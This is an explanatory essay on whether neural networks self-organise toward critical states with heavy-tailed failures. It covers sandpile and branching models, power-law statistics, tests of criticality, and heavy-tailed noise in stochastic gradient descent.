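# Do trained learning systems drift toward critical states with heavy-tailed failures?

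## The question and the terms it uses

Self-organised criticality is the tendency of some systems to move to a critical point through their own dynamics and stay there. A critical point is the boundary between a regime where disturbances die out and one where they grow. Physicists usually illustrate the idea with a sandpile, which steepens as grains fall on it until one more grain can shift a handful of others or bring down the whole slope. Researchers have used related models to explain earthquakes, forest fires and bursts of activity in the brain.

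Some researchers have proposed something similar for artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI. If they are right, training a network, enlarging it and repeatedly updating it may push it toward a state in which a small change can cause a failure of almost any size. The proposal combines several claims that need separate evidence, and its terms come from machine learning, statistics and physics.

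### Training and updating a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The six language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open release from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have between about 1 billion and 380 billion weights. A training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a body of examples.

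The basic method is gradient descent. At each step the program computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, which gives the slope of the loss, and then moves all the weights a short way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × slope

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the examples, and most developers use refinements of this rule, but the simple version is enough here. The slope changes as the weights move, and the rate at which it changes is the curvature. With a single weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss. With billions of weights, there is a curvature for every direction of movement, and the Hessian matrix, a table of second derivatives, describes them all. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient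 Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, call this number the sharpness. High sharpness means a narrow valley, where a long step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the far wall, so the steps remain stable only up to a sharpness of 2/η.

Training rarely ends with the first run. Continual updating means any further training, editing or patching of a model after it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers often improve deployed systems by continual fine-tuning, which is more training on new data, because this avoids repeating the expensive first stage. A model may also go through many such changes before release. The largest K2-Horizon model went through two phases of pre-training and four further stages on more carefully chosen data. Its developers then trained five specialised versions, merged their weights into one model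 and trained that model again on demonstrations. Each stage began from the weights the previous one produced, so a weakness from an early stage could in principle survive into later ones.

### What counts as the size of a failure

Failure size is how large a failure is on a stated scale. Researchers have measured several quite different things under this heading.

| Kind of failure | What the size measures | Upper limit |
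|---|---|---|
| Loss spike | How far the training loss jumps above its recent level | No fixed limit |
| Ability lost after an update | The fall in a test score | The score before the update |
| Severity of a wrong answer | A grade from human or automated judges | The top of the grading scale |
| Cascade across models or software | The number of components affected | The number of connected components |

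The size of a system's failures is separate from their frequency. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 language models and graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but the number of errors fell more slowly with increasing severity for DeepSeek.

A finding about one kind of failure does not carry over to another. A loss spike happens during training, and the finished model may show no trace of it. A severe wrong answer comes from a finished model whose weights are no longer changing. A cascade depends on how people have connected many systems, which cannot be measured inside one network. Evidence that loss spikes have a heavy tail would therefore not be evidence about the other three kinds of failure in the table.

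### Heavy tails and power laws

Many quantities have a typical size. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives human height as an example. The tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, but the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

The usual yardstick for comparing such cases is the exponential law, under which every fixed addition to the size divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. A heavy tail is a distribution in which large events become rare more slowly than this. A power law is the best-known case. Under a power law every fixed multiplication of the size divides the chance by the same factor, so that for large s

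P(size > s) ≈ C × s^(−a)

where C is a constant and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 1, an event ten times larger is ten times rarer.

The two laws diverge quickly as event size increases. Suppose one event in 10 exceeds size 10 under both an exponential law and a power law with a = 1. Under the exponential law, one event in 100 exceeds size 20 and one in ten billion exceeds size 100. Under the power law, one in 20 exceeds size 20 and one in 100 exceeds size 100.

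Every power law has a heavy tail, but not every heavy-tailed distribution is a power law, as the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) points out. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed. So is the stretched exponential, which decays exponentially in a fractional power of the size. Newman finds that the abundance of North American bird species probably follows a lognormal distribution and that the size of people's email address books seems to follow a stretched exponential. Both quantities range over several powers of ten, so a wide range of sizes is weak evidence for a power law in particular.

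Many papers report the exponent of the density, meaning the chance of a size close to s. That exponent is a + 1, and it is easily mistaken for the tail exponent a. Converted to tail exponents, Newman's estimates are 0.80 for the intensity of wars, 0.83 for solar flares, 1.30 for the populations of American cities and 2.04 for citations of scientific papers.

The value a = 1 matters because the mean is infinite when a is 1 or less. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls such distributions extremely heavy-tailed. With a = 1 and a smallest size of 1, events between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 to the average, events between 10 and 100 contribute another 2.3, and so does every further tenfold band, so the sum grows without limit. Any actual set of measurements still has a finite average, but Newman explains that the average of one sample is no reliable guide to the average of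 the next, because a single huge event can dominate it. Real systems also have a largest possible event, since a cascade cannot reach more machines than exist. When a is below 1, the true average depends mainly on that limit.

The shape of the tail affects how well a developer can plan for future failures. If a developer has logged 1,000 failures under the exponential law above, the largest would typically have a size of around 30, and after a million failures it would be around 60. Under the power law with a = 1, the largest would be around 1,000 after 1,000 failures and around a million after a million. Planning for a failure twice as bad as the worst so far would therefore be fairly safe under the exponential law but badly inadequate under the power law, and the developer could not tell this from a record of small failures.

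Heavy tails also change how large totals arise. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares two ways of reaching an extreme total under a bell curve. Two separate deviations of three standard deviations have a joint chance of roughly two in a million, while one deviation of six has a chance of about one in a billion, so a disaster normally requires several bad events. With a heavy tail, a single huge event is the more likely cause, and the chance of a very large total is close to the chance that the largest event alone is that large. Physicists call this the principle of the single big jump, which *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) extends to a range of physical processes. When failures are heavy-tailed, a safety programme that prevents most of them may therefore prevent only a small part of the total damage.

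Whether a tail is heavy can depend on the choice of scale. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) illustrates this with earthquakes. The number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each step of magnitude, which is an exponential law. But each step multiplies the energy by about 32, so the same earthquakes follow a power law in energy, with the exponent *a* close to 0.67. The problem is harder for Wang's severity grades, which Wang fits with the seismologists' formula for magnitudes. There is no agreed conversion from grades to harm, and a scale that stops at 4 cannot show how a tail behaves at very large sizes.

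### Disturbances that fade, persist or grow

The simplest model of a critical point is the branching process, in which each event can cause further events. Corral and Font-Clos describe it with dominoes set out as a tree. A falling piece can knock over two others, each with probability p. The branching parameter σ is the average number of pieces that a falling piece knocks over, which here equals 2p. An avalanche is the whole chain of falls from one initial push, and its size is the number of pieces that fall.

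If σ is below 1 the process is subcritical. Each generation of falls is on average smaller than the one before, and the mean avalanche size is

1 + σ + σ² + σ³ + … = 1/(1 − σ)

The average avalanche size is 10 at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. If σ is above 1, the process is supercritical and some avalanches never stop. In the domino model at σ = 1.1, about one push in three starts such an avalanche. In a finite system, it would continue until no pieces were left.

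At σ = 1 the process is critical. Every avalanche eventually dies out, but the mean size is infinite. For large n, the chance of an avalanche of exactly n pieces falls as n^(−3/2), so the chance of one with at least n pieces falls as n^(−1/2). The tail exponent is therefore a = 1/2, and avalanches of at least 100n pieces are only ten times rarer than those of at least n. Other rules for how many events each event causes give the same exponent, provided that the variance of this number is finite.

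Just below the critical point, the power law holds only over a limited range. In the domino model, it holds up to sizes of about 1/(1 − σ)², beyond which the distribution falls exponentially. This limit is about 100 at σ = 0.9 and about 10,000 at σ = 0.99, so a researcher whose largest avalanche has 1,000 pieces would struggle to tell σ = 0.99 from σ = 1. Systems near a critical point but not at it are called quasi-critical, and quasi-criticality is probably the more realistic possibility to test in real networks.

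### Three claims and the evidence for each

The proposal that learning systems drift toward critical states with heavy-tailed failures combines an instability claim, a tail claim and a causal claim.

The instability claim is that learning systems come to sit near a boundary between stable and unstable behaviour. To test it, researchers need a measurable quantity with a known critical value. One candidate is sharpness, which concerns the stability of training steps. Two others, the branching parameter and the Lyapunov exponent λ, concern signals passing through the layers. The branching parameter is the ratio of a network's output activity to its input activity, and λ is the rate at which a tiny change in the input grows or shrinks from layer to layer. A network could be close to the boundary for training steps and far from the one for signals. Even a single boundary can be hard to define.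 The 2/η limit on sharpness strictly applies to plain gradient descent on the full set of examples, so Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, had to devise a more general test before they could look for the same effect in language models. Drift also requires that training itself moves the quantity to its critical value and returns it there after a disturbance. A network that starts at the critical value because engineers chose its initial weights that way is not evidence of drift.

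The tail claim is that failures of some stated kind have a heavy tail, or more specifically a power law. It needs many failures on one scale, preferably over several powers of ten, and a comparison with rival distributions. The common shortcut is to plot the sizes on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Newman tried this on a million artificial numbers with a true density exponent of 2.5 and obtained 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. A better estimate from n events above a threshold s_min is

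a = n / Σ ln(s_i / s_min)

with a standard error of about a/√n. If a is 1 and there are 25 events, the error is 0.2, so the data could not settle whether the mean is finite. Large training runs are expensive and few, which makes this a serious obstacle for some kinds of failure.

The causal claim is that nearness to the instability produces the heavy tail. It could be false even if the other two claims are true. Newman reports the conventional view that many mechanisms produce power laws, and a critical point is only one of them. If criticality is the explanation, the largest avalanches should also grow in a regular way with the size of the system, a check known as finite-size scaling. Avalanche durations should follow a power law too, and the size and duration exponents should be consistent with each other. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), which looks for avalanches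 in the signals of deep networks, uses the condition that the mean size of avalanches of duration D grows as D^γ, where γ is the tail exponent of the durations divided by that of the sizes. For the critical branching process, the duration exponent is 1 and the size exponent is 1/2, so γ = 2, and avalanches that last twice as long are on average four times as large.

An intervention would be more convincing than any of these checks. If researchers moved a network away from its critical point, changed nothing else and saw the largest failures shrink by the predicted amount, the result would directly support the causal claim. Developers could then limit a system's worst failures by keeping it a little further from the critical point. If the heavy tail comes from somewhere else, such as a few very unusual training examples, the same precaution could reduce performance without shrinking the worst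 failures.

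## How a system can tune itself to a critical point

In the domino model, σ equals 1 only if someone sets the probability p to exactly one half. Most critical points likewise require precise adjustment of temperature or some other quantity, so a natural system would be at one only by coincidence. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, described a model that moves to its critical point by itself. They suggested that many natural systems do the same, which would explain why fluctuations with power-law statistics appear in things as different as the flow of the Nile and the light of stars.

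### The sandpile model

The model is a square grid of cells, each holding a whole number of grains. In its usual form it has four rules:

1. Add one grain to a random cell.
2. Any cell with four or more grains topples, losing four grains and giving one to each of its four neighbours.
3. A cell at the edge has fewer neighbours, and the grains that would have gone to the missing ones leave the grid.
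4. Toppling continues until every cell has three grains or fewer. Only then does the next grain arrive.

The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings that one added grain causes, and its area is the number of different cells that topple. Its duration is the number of rounds it takes, if all the overloaded cells topple together in each round.

Suppose every cell of a 3 × 3 grid holds 3 grains and one more lands on the centre cell.

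| Round | Cells that topple | Grains lost over the edge | Rows of the grid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 3-3-3, 3-4-3, 3-3-3 |
| 1 | The centre | 0 | 3-4-3, 4-0-4, 3-4-3 |
| 2 | The middle cell of each side | 4 | 5-0-5, 0-4-0, 5-0-5 |
| 3 | The centre and the four corners | 8 | 1-3-1, 3-0-3, 1-3-1 |

One grain has caused 10 topplings and sent 12 of the 28 grains over the edge. The area is only 9, because the centre toppled twice. The next three grains dropped on the centre cause no topplings, and the fourth sets off an avalanche of 6 topplings. All these grains are identical, so their effects differ only because earlier grains and avalanches changed the state of the pile.

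In their 1987 simulations, Bak and his co-authors let overloaded grids of 50 × 50 cells collapse until they were stable, then disturbed them one cell at a time. The sizes of the resulting avalanches followed a power law over about two powers of ten, with a density exponent of 0.98. This corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0, which is so heavy-tailed that only the size of the grid limits the avalanches. In *Self-organized criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) also started from a flat surface and built the pile up one unit at a time. The distribution of avalanche sizes was indistinguishable from the first one. They then removed up to a quarter of the connections between cells and still found power laws. The pile seemed to reach the same state whether it started overloaded or flat, and it didn't need a perfectly regular grid to do so.

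### Why the pile settles at the critical point

This is easiest to understand if we close the edges and stop adding sand, so that the number of grains stays fixed. Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues did this in *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, using a variant by the physicist S. S. Manna in which any cell with two or more grains sends two of them to random neighbours. The activity soon dies out if the grid has few grains and goes on indefinitely if it has many. In two dimensions the boundary lies at about 0.717 grains per cell, and lasting activity rises smoothly from zero as the density passes this value. This is an ordinary phase transition, and the density is its control parameter, the quantity that determines which side of the transition the system is on.

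When the edges are opened and sand is added again, grains arrive only while the pile is quiet and leave only while it is active. The density therefore rises during quiet periods and falls during activity, and the pile can settle only at the critical density.

Buendía, di Santo and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition*, express this balance in two equations. Let E be the average number of grains per cell, E_c its critical value and ρ the share of cells that are above the threshold. Then

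rate of change of ρ = ω(E − E_c)ρ − bρ²

rate of change of E = h − ερ

where ω and b are positive constants, h is the rate at which grains arrive and ε measures how quickly activity removes them. The first equation makes activity grow when E is above E_c and fade when it is below. The second makes E rise in quiet periods and fall in active ones. Both rates of change are zero when ρ = h/ε, which puts E at E_c + bh/(ωε). With b and ω equal to 1, the pile settles 0.1 above the critical density if h is a tenth of ε, and 0.001 above it if h is a thousandth of ε. The arrangement resembles a thermostat, except that nobody has chosen the set point, which follows from the toppling rule.

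The same feedback can tune the dominoes. *Self-organization without conservation* (Bonachela and Muñoz, 2009) reviews a version of the branching process in which p is the share of sites one grain short of toppling. Every avalanche therefore changes p for the next one. Avalanches can run for at most m generations, and any grain that gets that far leaves the system. On average, σ^m grains leave for each one that arrives. With m = 10, the average loss is about 0.35 grains at σ = 0.9, so sand accumulates and σ rises. At σ = 1.1, the loss is about 2.6 grains, so σ falls. Gains and losses match only at σ = 1, and fluctuations around this value shrink as the system gets larger.

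It is debatable whether this counts as having no tuning. The fourth rule of the sandpile requires something to watch the grid and hold back the next grain until the avalanche is over. Dickman and colleagues call this supervisor a "baby-sitter". Without it, grains have to arrive at a steady rate h, and the pile is exactly critical only in the limit where h goes to zero, so h has to be tuned instead of σ. This is still an improvement, because a very slow drive arises more easily in nature than an exact value of σ. Tectonic plates, for instance, move extremely slowly compared with an earthquake.

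### What happens when the conditions fail

The account so far requires the drive to be much slower than the avalanches, and toppling to conserve grains, at least nearly. Bak and colleagues recognised in 1988 that if the drive is too fast, avalanches overlap, the slope of the pile rises above its critical value, and the power law no longer extends to the longest times.

Conservation matters because a grain that lands in the middle of the grid can leave only if avalanches carry it to the edge. A grain moving at random needs roughly L² moves to leave a grid L cells wide, so the average avalanche must grow in proportion to L², which is impossible if avalanches have a fixed maximum size. If grains can also vanish inside the pile, large avalanches are no longer necessary. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) concludes that any fixed chance of losing sand in the interior,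 however small, destroys self-organised criticality.

The self-tuning branching process gives a rough estimate of a leak's effect. Suppose a share q of the grains vanishes between one site and the next. In the calculation that Bonachela and Muñoz review, the feedback still brings p to one half, but the branching parameter is now 1 − q. A 1% leak therefore limits the power law to sizes of about 10,000, just as setting σ to 0.99 does in the domino model.

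Extra grains added between avalanches can make up for the leak, but only if they arrive at the right rate. In a process with 15 generations and 65,535 sites that loses a quarter of its grains, each empty site must have a probability of about 0.00023 of gaining a grain between avalanches. The system settles on the subcritical side if the rate is lower and on the supercritical side if it is higher. The right rate also depends on the system's size, so somebody would have to retune it every time the system was enlarged.

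Models of this kind are quasi-critical, which means they keep moving back and forth across the transition. The extra grains push the system past it, and a large avalanche then drains the system well below it. In a conserving pile these excursions shrink as the grid grows, but here they do not. The avalanche sizes can still look like a power law over several powers of ten. Buendía and colleagues put models of forest fires, earthquakes and brain activity in this class. The distinction between critical and quasi-critical matters less to someone worried about failures than to a physicist, because a power law over three powers of ten is a serious problem even if it stops there. It matters more for predicting whether the largest failures will keep growing as the system does.

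A different departure occurs when the transition between quiet and activity is abrupt. In *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions* (2016), di Santo, Burioni and colleagues produced an abrupt transition by changing one rule in Manna's sandpile. When a cell received grains from several neighbours at once, its threshold dropped from 3 to 1 for one time step, so activity made further activity easier. Most avalanches then followed a power law, but others, which the physicists call "kings", swept through the entire grid at fairly regular intervals and far more often than the power law would predict.

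Kings occur because both the quiet and the active state are stable over a range of densities. Slow driving can load the pile well into this range without any visible effect. A small patch of activity shrinks because it loses more at its border than it gains inside, but a patch above a certain radius expands across the whole system and drains the pile. The loading then starts again. This process, called self-organised bistability, may be worse for forecasting than a critical state, because forecasters cannot anticipate kings from a record of small and medium-sized events.

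Real sand seems to behave this way. Early experimenters looked for power-law avalanches in sandpiles but found very large ones at almost regular intervals, because moving grains tend to keep moving and drag others along. Buendía and colleagues therefore think bistability describes real sandpiles better than self-organised criticality does. They report that experimenters have found criticality more easily in piles of rice and superconductors.

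The four possible combinations are as follows.

| Transition | Very slow drive and no leaks | Leaks or a faster drive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Self-organised criticality | Quasi-criticality |
| Abrupt | Self-organised bistability, with kings | Collective oscillations between quiet and activity |

### The disputed earthquake model

A model of earthquakes that Olami, Feder and Christensen published in 1992 shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. Each cell of a square grid carries a stress, which rises at the same slow rate everywhere. When the stress in a cell reaches 1, the cell topples. Its stress drops to zero, and each of its four neighbours receives a fraction α of what it held. The model conserves stress if α is 0.25. *Scaling features in the Olami-Feder-Christensen model* (Kumar, Chhimpa and Yadav, 2026) describes α = 0.21 as the physically relevant value. At that value,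 each toppling passes on 84% of the stress and loses the rest.

Early simulations seemed to show criticality for α as low as 0.05. At α = 0.21, the avalanche sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.8. This made the model the leading example of self-organised criticality without conservation.

Later work has mostly gone against that reading. *Random Neighbor Theory of the Olami-Feder-Christensen Earthquake Model* treats a version in which cells pass their stress to randomly chosen cells. Its exact equations yield a critical state only when the model conserves stress. But the limit of the power law rises extremely fast as α approaches 0.25. Bonachela and Muñoz give its growth as exp(4/(1 − 4α)), which is about 70 billion at α = 0.21, ignoring any constant factor. A branching process with the same 16% leak but no loading between avalanches would have a limit of about 40. Loading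 can evidently bring a system so close to criticality that no practical simulation would reveal the difference.

Drossel, in *The complex scaling behavior of non-conserved self-organized critical systems*, found that avalanche sizes in the version on an ordinary grid also depend on how many decimal places the computer keeps. On a grid 200 cells wide with α = 0.1, she looked at avalanches that began well away from the edge. The share of topplings that were avalanches of size 1 rose from 25% with single-precision numbers to 75% with double precision. Rounding had lifted cells exactly to the threshold when they should have stopped just short of it. Drossel concluded that the apparent power law comes from several overlapping effects, including large avalanches that start at the edges and synchronise whole regions of the grid. In a very large system with perfect arithmetic, she expects almost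 every avalanche to have size 1. Wissel and Drossel, in *The Olami-Feder-Christensen earthquake model in one dimension*, add that small changes to the rules, such as joining opposite edges of the grid, destroy the power laws.

Kumar and colleagues still describe the model as critical, citing work by Lise and Paczuski in which avalanches within parts of the grid scaled consistently, with the same exponents whatever the value of α. But their own simulations show an effect of the lost stress. With α = 0.25, the size of an avalanche minus its area, which was 1 in the 3 × 3 example, follows a power law. With α = 0.21 it does not, though the sizes themselves still appear to. On balance, the model is probably quasi-critical. Physicists have disagreed about it for more than thirty years, even though it has only two rules and can be run for a billion avalanches, so a power law in a few dozen neural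 network failures is unlikely to settle whether the network is critical.

### Tests of criticality

Since a power law alone does not establish criticality, Bonachela and Muñoz require a critical system to pass the test of finite-size scaling as well. For a system of width L, the test assumes that

P(size > s) = s^(−a) × F(s/L^k)

where k is a second exponent and F is a function that is roughly constant at first and falls quickly once s approaches L^k. A researcher measures avalanches in systems of several widths and plots s^a × P(size > s) against s/L^k. If one choice of a and k makes all the curves coincide, the system passes. In a one-dimensional version of Manna's sandpile, Dickman and colleagues estimated k at 2.21, so doubling the width makes the largest avalanches about 4.6 times as large. In a subcritical system, by contrast, the limit depends on σ and stays where it is when the system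 grows.

Bak and his co-authors used this test in 1988 on avalanche durations, with grids between 10 and 50 cells wide, and their curves coincided. Much larger simulations later showed that the original sandpile does not obey simple finite-size scaling. Buendía and colleagues attribute this to its deterministic toppling rule, which conserves many quantities besides the number of grains. Manna's version, which moves grains at random, does obey simple scaling. The original sandpile also settles at a density that differs from the critical density of the closed pile, but only in the fourth decimal place (both are near 2.125 grains per cell). Agreement over a fivefold range of widths was not enough to establish simple scaling, so a test on neural networks would need a wider range of sizes, with networks that differ as little as possible in other ways.

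It is easier to check the rule that mean size grows with duration D as D^γ, where γ is the duration tail exponent divided by the size tail exponent, because this needs only one system. The rule follows because an avalanche lasts longer than D when its size exceeds roughly D^γ. If a is the size exponent, the probability of this is proportional to D^(−γa), so γa is the duration exponent. For Manna's sandpile, di Santo and colleagues give tail exponents of 0.26 for size and 0.48 for duration, which makes γ about 1.85. An error of only 0.05 in the size exponent could move this prediction as low as 1.5 or as high as 2.3, so the check is informative only if the exponents are very accurate.

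The derivation also doesn't involve a critical point. Any process with power-law sizes and a close link between size and duration will satisfy the relation, so agreement is fairly weak evidence for criticality, though a clear violation is good evidence against it. Agreement also doesn't rule out bistability. The ordinary avalanches in the modified sandpile have tail exponents of 0.5 for size and 1 for duration, the same as a critical branching process, so someone who recorded only these avalanches would miss the kings.

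The shape of avalanches, meaning their average activity at each moment from start to end, can help here. In a critical system, avalanches of different durations D should have the same shape after rescaling, with a height that grows as D^(γ−1). If γ is 2, avalanches that last twice as long should be twice as high. In di Santo and colleagues' model, the average shape of the ordinary avalanches was close to a semicircle. The kings formed a triangle, because their activity spreads and then dies away, each at a steady speed.

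All these tests require the researcher to know where one avalanche ends and the next begins. This is easy in a simulated sandpile, where the next grain is added only after the current avalanche stops. In continuous signals, the boundaries depend on the chosen threshold and time window, and *Self-Organization Toward Criticality by Synaptic Plasticity*, a review of brain models, points out that this choice can change the measured exponents. The same difficulty arises for avalanches in artificial networks.

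### What a learning system would need

Dickman and colleagues describe how to produce self-organised criticality in a system with an ordinary phase transition. The control parameter is raised slightly whenever the system is quiet, and activity lowers it. For a learning system, this method implies four requirements.

| Requirement | In the sandpile | In a learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drive | One grain at a time | Training steps or updates that each change the system only slightly, compared with how fast a failure runs its course |
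| Threshold | Four grains in a cell | A level of strain at which a component stops absorbing disturbances and fails |
| Spreading rule | One grain to each neighbour | A way for one failure to bring other components closer to failing |
| Feedback onto the control parameter | Density rises in quiet periods and falls during avalanches | A measurable quantity that rises while things go well and that failures push back down |

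Feedback is the most demanding of the four. A system with only the first three can suffer large cascades, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be near a critical point. The feedback also has to be part of the system's own dynamics. If an engineer lowers the learning rate after every loss spike, then by Dickman and colleagues' standard the engineer is tuning the network. If the engineer is counted as part of the system, the claim is about networks together with their developers.

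Conservation is not on the list because quasi-criticality does not require it. A network in training has no obvious conserved quantity like the grains in a pile, so quasi-criticality is probably the most we should expect. *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) applies such a list to a smooth version of the Game of Life, a grid simulation. A conserved resource moves that system toward a transition without outside adjustment, but the mechanism that should bring it back from the sparse side works imperfectly. The paper therefore compares the system with self-organised criticality but does not count it as a clear case.

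The speed of the feedback also matters. According to *Self-Organization Toward Criticality by Synaptic Plasticity*, fast changes in the connections between nerve cells keep a model network close to its critical point, but the network almost certainly leaves that state when those changes are switched off. Slow, lasting changes can bring a network to the critical point and leave it there. The weights of most deployed models stay fixed between updates, so any feedback that acted during training has stopped. Such a model can be near a critical point only if training stored that state in the weights. Researchers can test this by measuring the same quantity during training and after freezing the weights.

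## How heavy tails arise without a critical point

The survey *Complex Systems* (2011) describes mechanisms that can produce power laws without a critical point. Some of the simplest require much less of a neural network than the sandpile mechanism, which needs a slow drive, a threshold, a spreading rule and feedback.

### Repeated random multiplication

Suppose that at each step a process multiplies a quantity x by a random factor A and then adds a small random push B:

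new x = A × x + B

The mathematician Harry Kesten analysed processes of this kind in 1973. If A is usually below 1, x shrinks most of the time, but the push keeps it from shrinking to zero. Several values of A above 1 in a row can still make x very large.

Let A be 2 with probability 0.2 and 1/2 with probability 0.8. When x is large the push hardly matters, so x exceeds s only if it was above s/2 and doubled, or above 2s and halved. Once the process has settled down,

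P(x > s) = 0.2 × P(x > s/2) + 0.8 × P(x > 2s)

If the tail is a power law, we can replace P(x > s) with s^(−a), which gives

1 = 0.2 × 2^a + 0.8 × 2^(−a)

The solution is a = 2, since 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. Values twice as large are therefore four times rarer. The general rule is that a solves E[A^a] = 1, where E means the average over the possible factors. (The exact theorem excludes cases like this one, where every factor is a power of the same number. Here the tail can wobble around s^(−2) at regular intervals.)

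Counting steps gives the same answer. The chance that doublings ever outnumber halvings by k is (0.2/0.8)^k, or one in 4^k, and at that point x has grown by a factor of 2^k. For example, the chance that x ever reaches ten net doublings, which multiply it by about 1,000, is about one in a million.

This process produces a power law without needing a special setting, and it has no avalanches. The tail exponent a is about 3.2 when the probability of doubling is 0.1, about 1.6 when it is 0.25, and 1 when it is one third. By contrast, a branching process has an unlimited power law only at σ = 1, where its tail exponent is 1/2. So if a network's tail exponent shifts smoothly as a setting changes, multiplication is a more likely explanation than criticality.

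The tail still gets heavier as this process approaches instability, although nothing like a sandpile is involved. As the probability of doubling approaches one half, a falls towards zero, and beyond one half x grows without limit. This link between instability and heavy tails complicates what would otherwise be the best test of the causal claim, which is to move a network away from an instability and see whether its largest failures shrink. If they did, that would show that the instability mattered, but not that the network had been in a critical state.

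### Heavy tails in stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that uses a random batch of examples at each step, is a process of this kind. Consider a model with a single weight x, which predicts a target y from an input z as x × z. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is z(zx − y), and a step on one example gives

new x = (1 − ηz²) × x + ηzy

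The factor 1 − ηz² is random because the examples differ. The curvature of the loss on one example is z². When z² exceeds 2/η, the step overshoots and multiplies x by a factor with magnitude greater than 1. A few examples can exceed this threshold even when the average curvature is well below it.

Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, worked this out for a linear model with d weights and batches of b examples, where the inputs follow a bell curve with variance v. The weights have infinite variance, meaning that a is 2 or less, once the learning rate reaches

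η = 2b / (v(d + b + 1))

With one weight and one example at a time, this threshold is 2/(3v), a third of the rate at which full-batch descent becomes unstable. Solving E[|A|^a] = 1 for the same case gives a = 4 at a learning rate of about 0.38/v, so raising the rate by about three quarters halves the tail exponent from 4 to 2. With 100 weights and v = 1, the threshold is about 0.02 for single examples, 0.18 for batches of 10 and 1.8 for batches of 1,000. Larger batches average out the extreme examples, so the threshold approaches the full-batch limit of 2/v.

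This can happen even when the inputs and targets all follow bell curves. The excess loss has a heavier tail than the weights. Near a minimum, it grows as the square of the distance from that minimum, so if the weights have tail exponent a, the excess loss has tail exponent a/2. Weights with infinite variance therefore imply an excess loss with an infinite mean.

Simulations of the linear model agreed with the theory, and the exponent a fell below 1 when η/b was large. Networks were harder to test because training each one thousands of times was impractical, so Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues instead treated the weights in each layer as independent samples from one distribution. In small fully connected networks, the estimated exponent was closely related to η/b in every layer. In an 11-layer image network with about 10 million weights, this was true of layers 2 to 8, but the weights in the first,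 ninth and tenth layers appeared to follow a bell curve.

These estimates are weaker evidence than the mathematics. Weights in a trained layer are not independent. The estimator also assumes a family of distributions whose exponent is at most 2, so it cannot distinguish a power law with a = 3 from a bell curve.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, extended the argument to a much wider class of training methods, including Adam, a refinement of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. Their main conditions are that steps bring the weights closer together on average, but sometimes push them apart even when they are far from the minimum. They also found that the tail can be light in the linear model if the inputs are bounded and the learning rate is small enough. In the one-weight example, the factor never exceeds 1 in size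 if no input has z² above 2/η.

Real inputs such as pixel values are bounded, so a particular training run may or may not have a heavy tail. The tail also depends on the training method. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues repeated their simulations with RMSProp, another adaptive method, most of the estimated exponents were around 2, which indicates Gaussian behaviour. The theory describes where the weights settle after many steps at a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower the rate during training. A real run may end before the largest excursions occur.

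### The dispute over gradient noise

If the push B is heavy-tailed, x has the same kind of tail. In training, this would happen if the gradient noise were heavy-tailed. Gradient noise is the difference between the slope on a batch and the slope on all the examples, and researchers had often assumed it was Gaussian because each batch averages over many examples.

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) disagreed in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*. They estimated tail exponents for the gradient noise in several image networks and reported heavy tails in all of them, with little change at larger batch sizes. They argued that heavy-tailed noise makes training jump out of narrow valleys in the loss, which could explain why SGD tends to end up in wide ones.

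In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) tested whether the noise is Gaussian. They paused training every 100 steps, drew 1,000 random batches, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions and applied standard tests of Gaussianity. With batches of 4,096 examples, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training. With 256 it looked Gaussian only early on, and with 32 it never did. They also pointed out that the earlier estimator assumes a particular family of distributions and independent noise in different weights, and is reliable only if both assumptions hold.

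Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, offered a reconciliation by distinguishing the slopes of all the weights at a single step from the slope of a single weight across many batches. They measured both in a small image network, holding its 62,006 weights fixed. Across weights, the slopes passed a test for a power law at 81.8% of steps. No individual weight passed that test across batches, and 66.8% of the weights passed a test for a bell curve. The heavy tail arose mostly because some weights have much steeper slopes than others. A typical weight did not receive the rare, enormous jolts from unlucky batches that would matter for failures.

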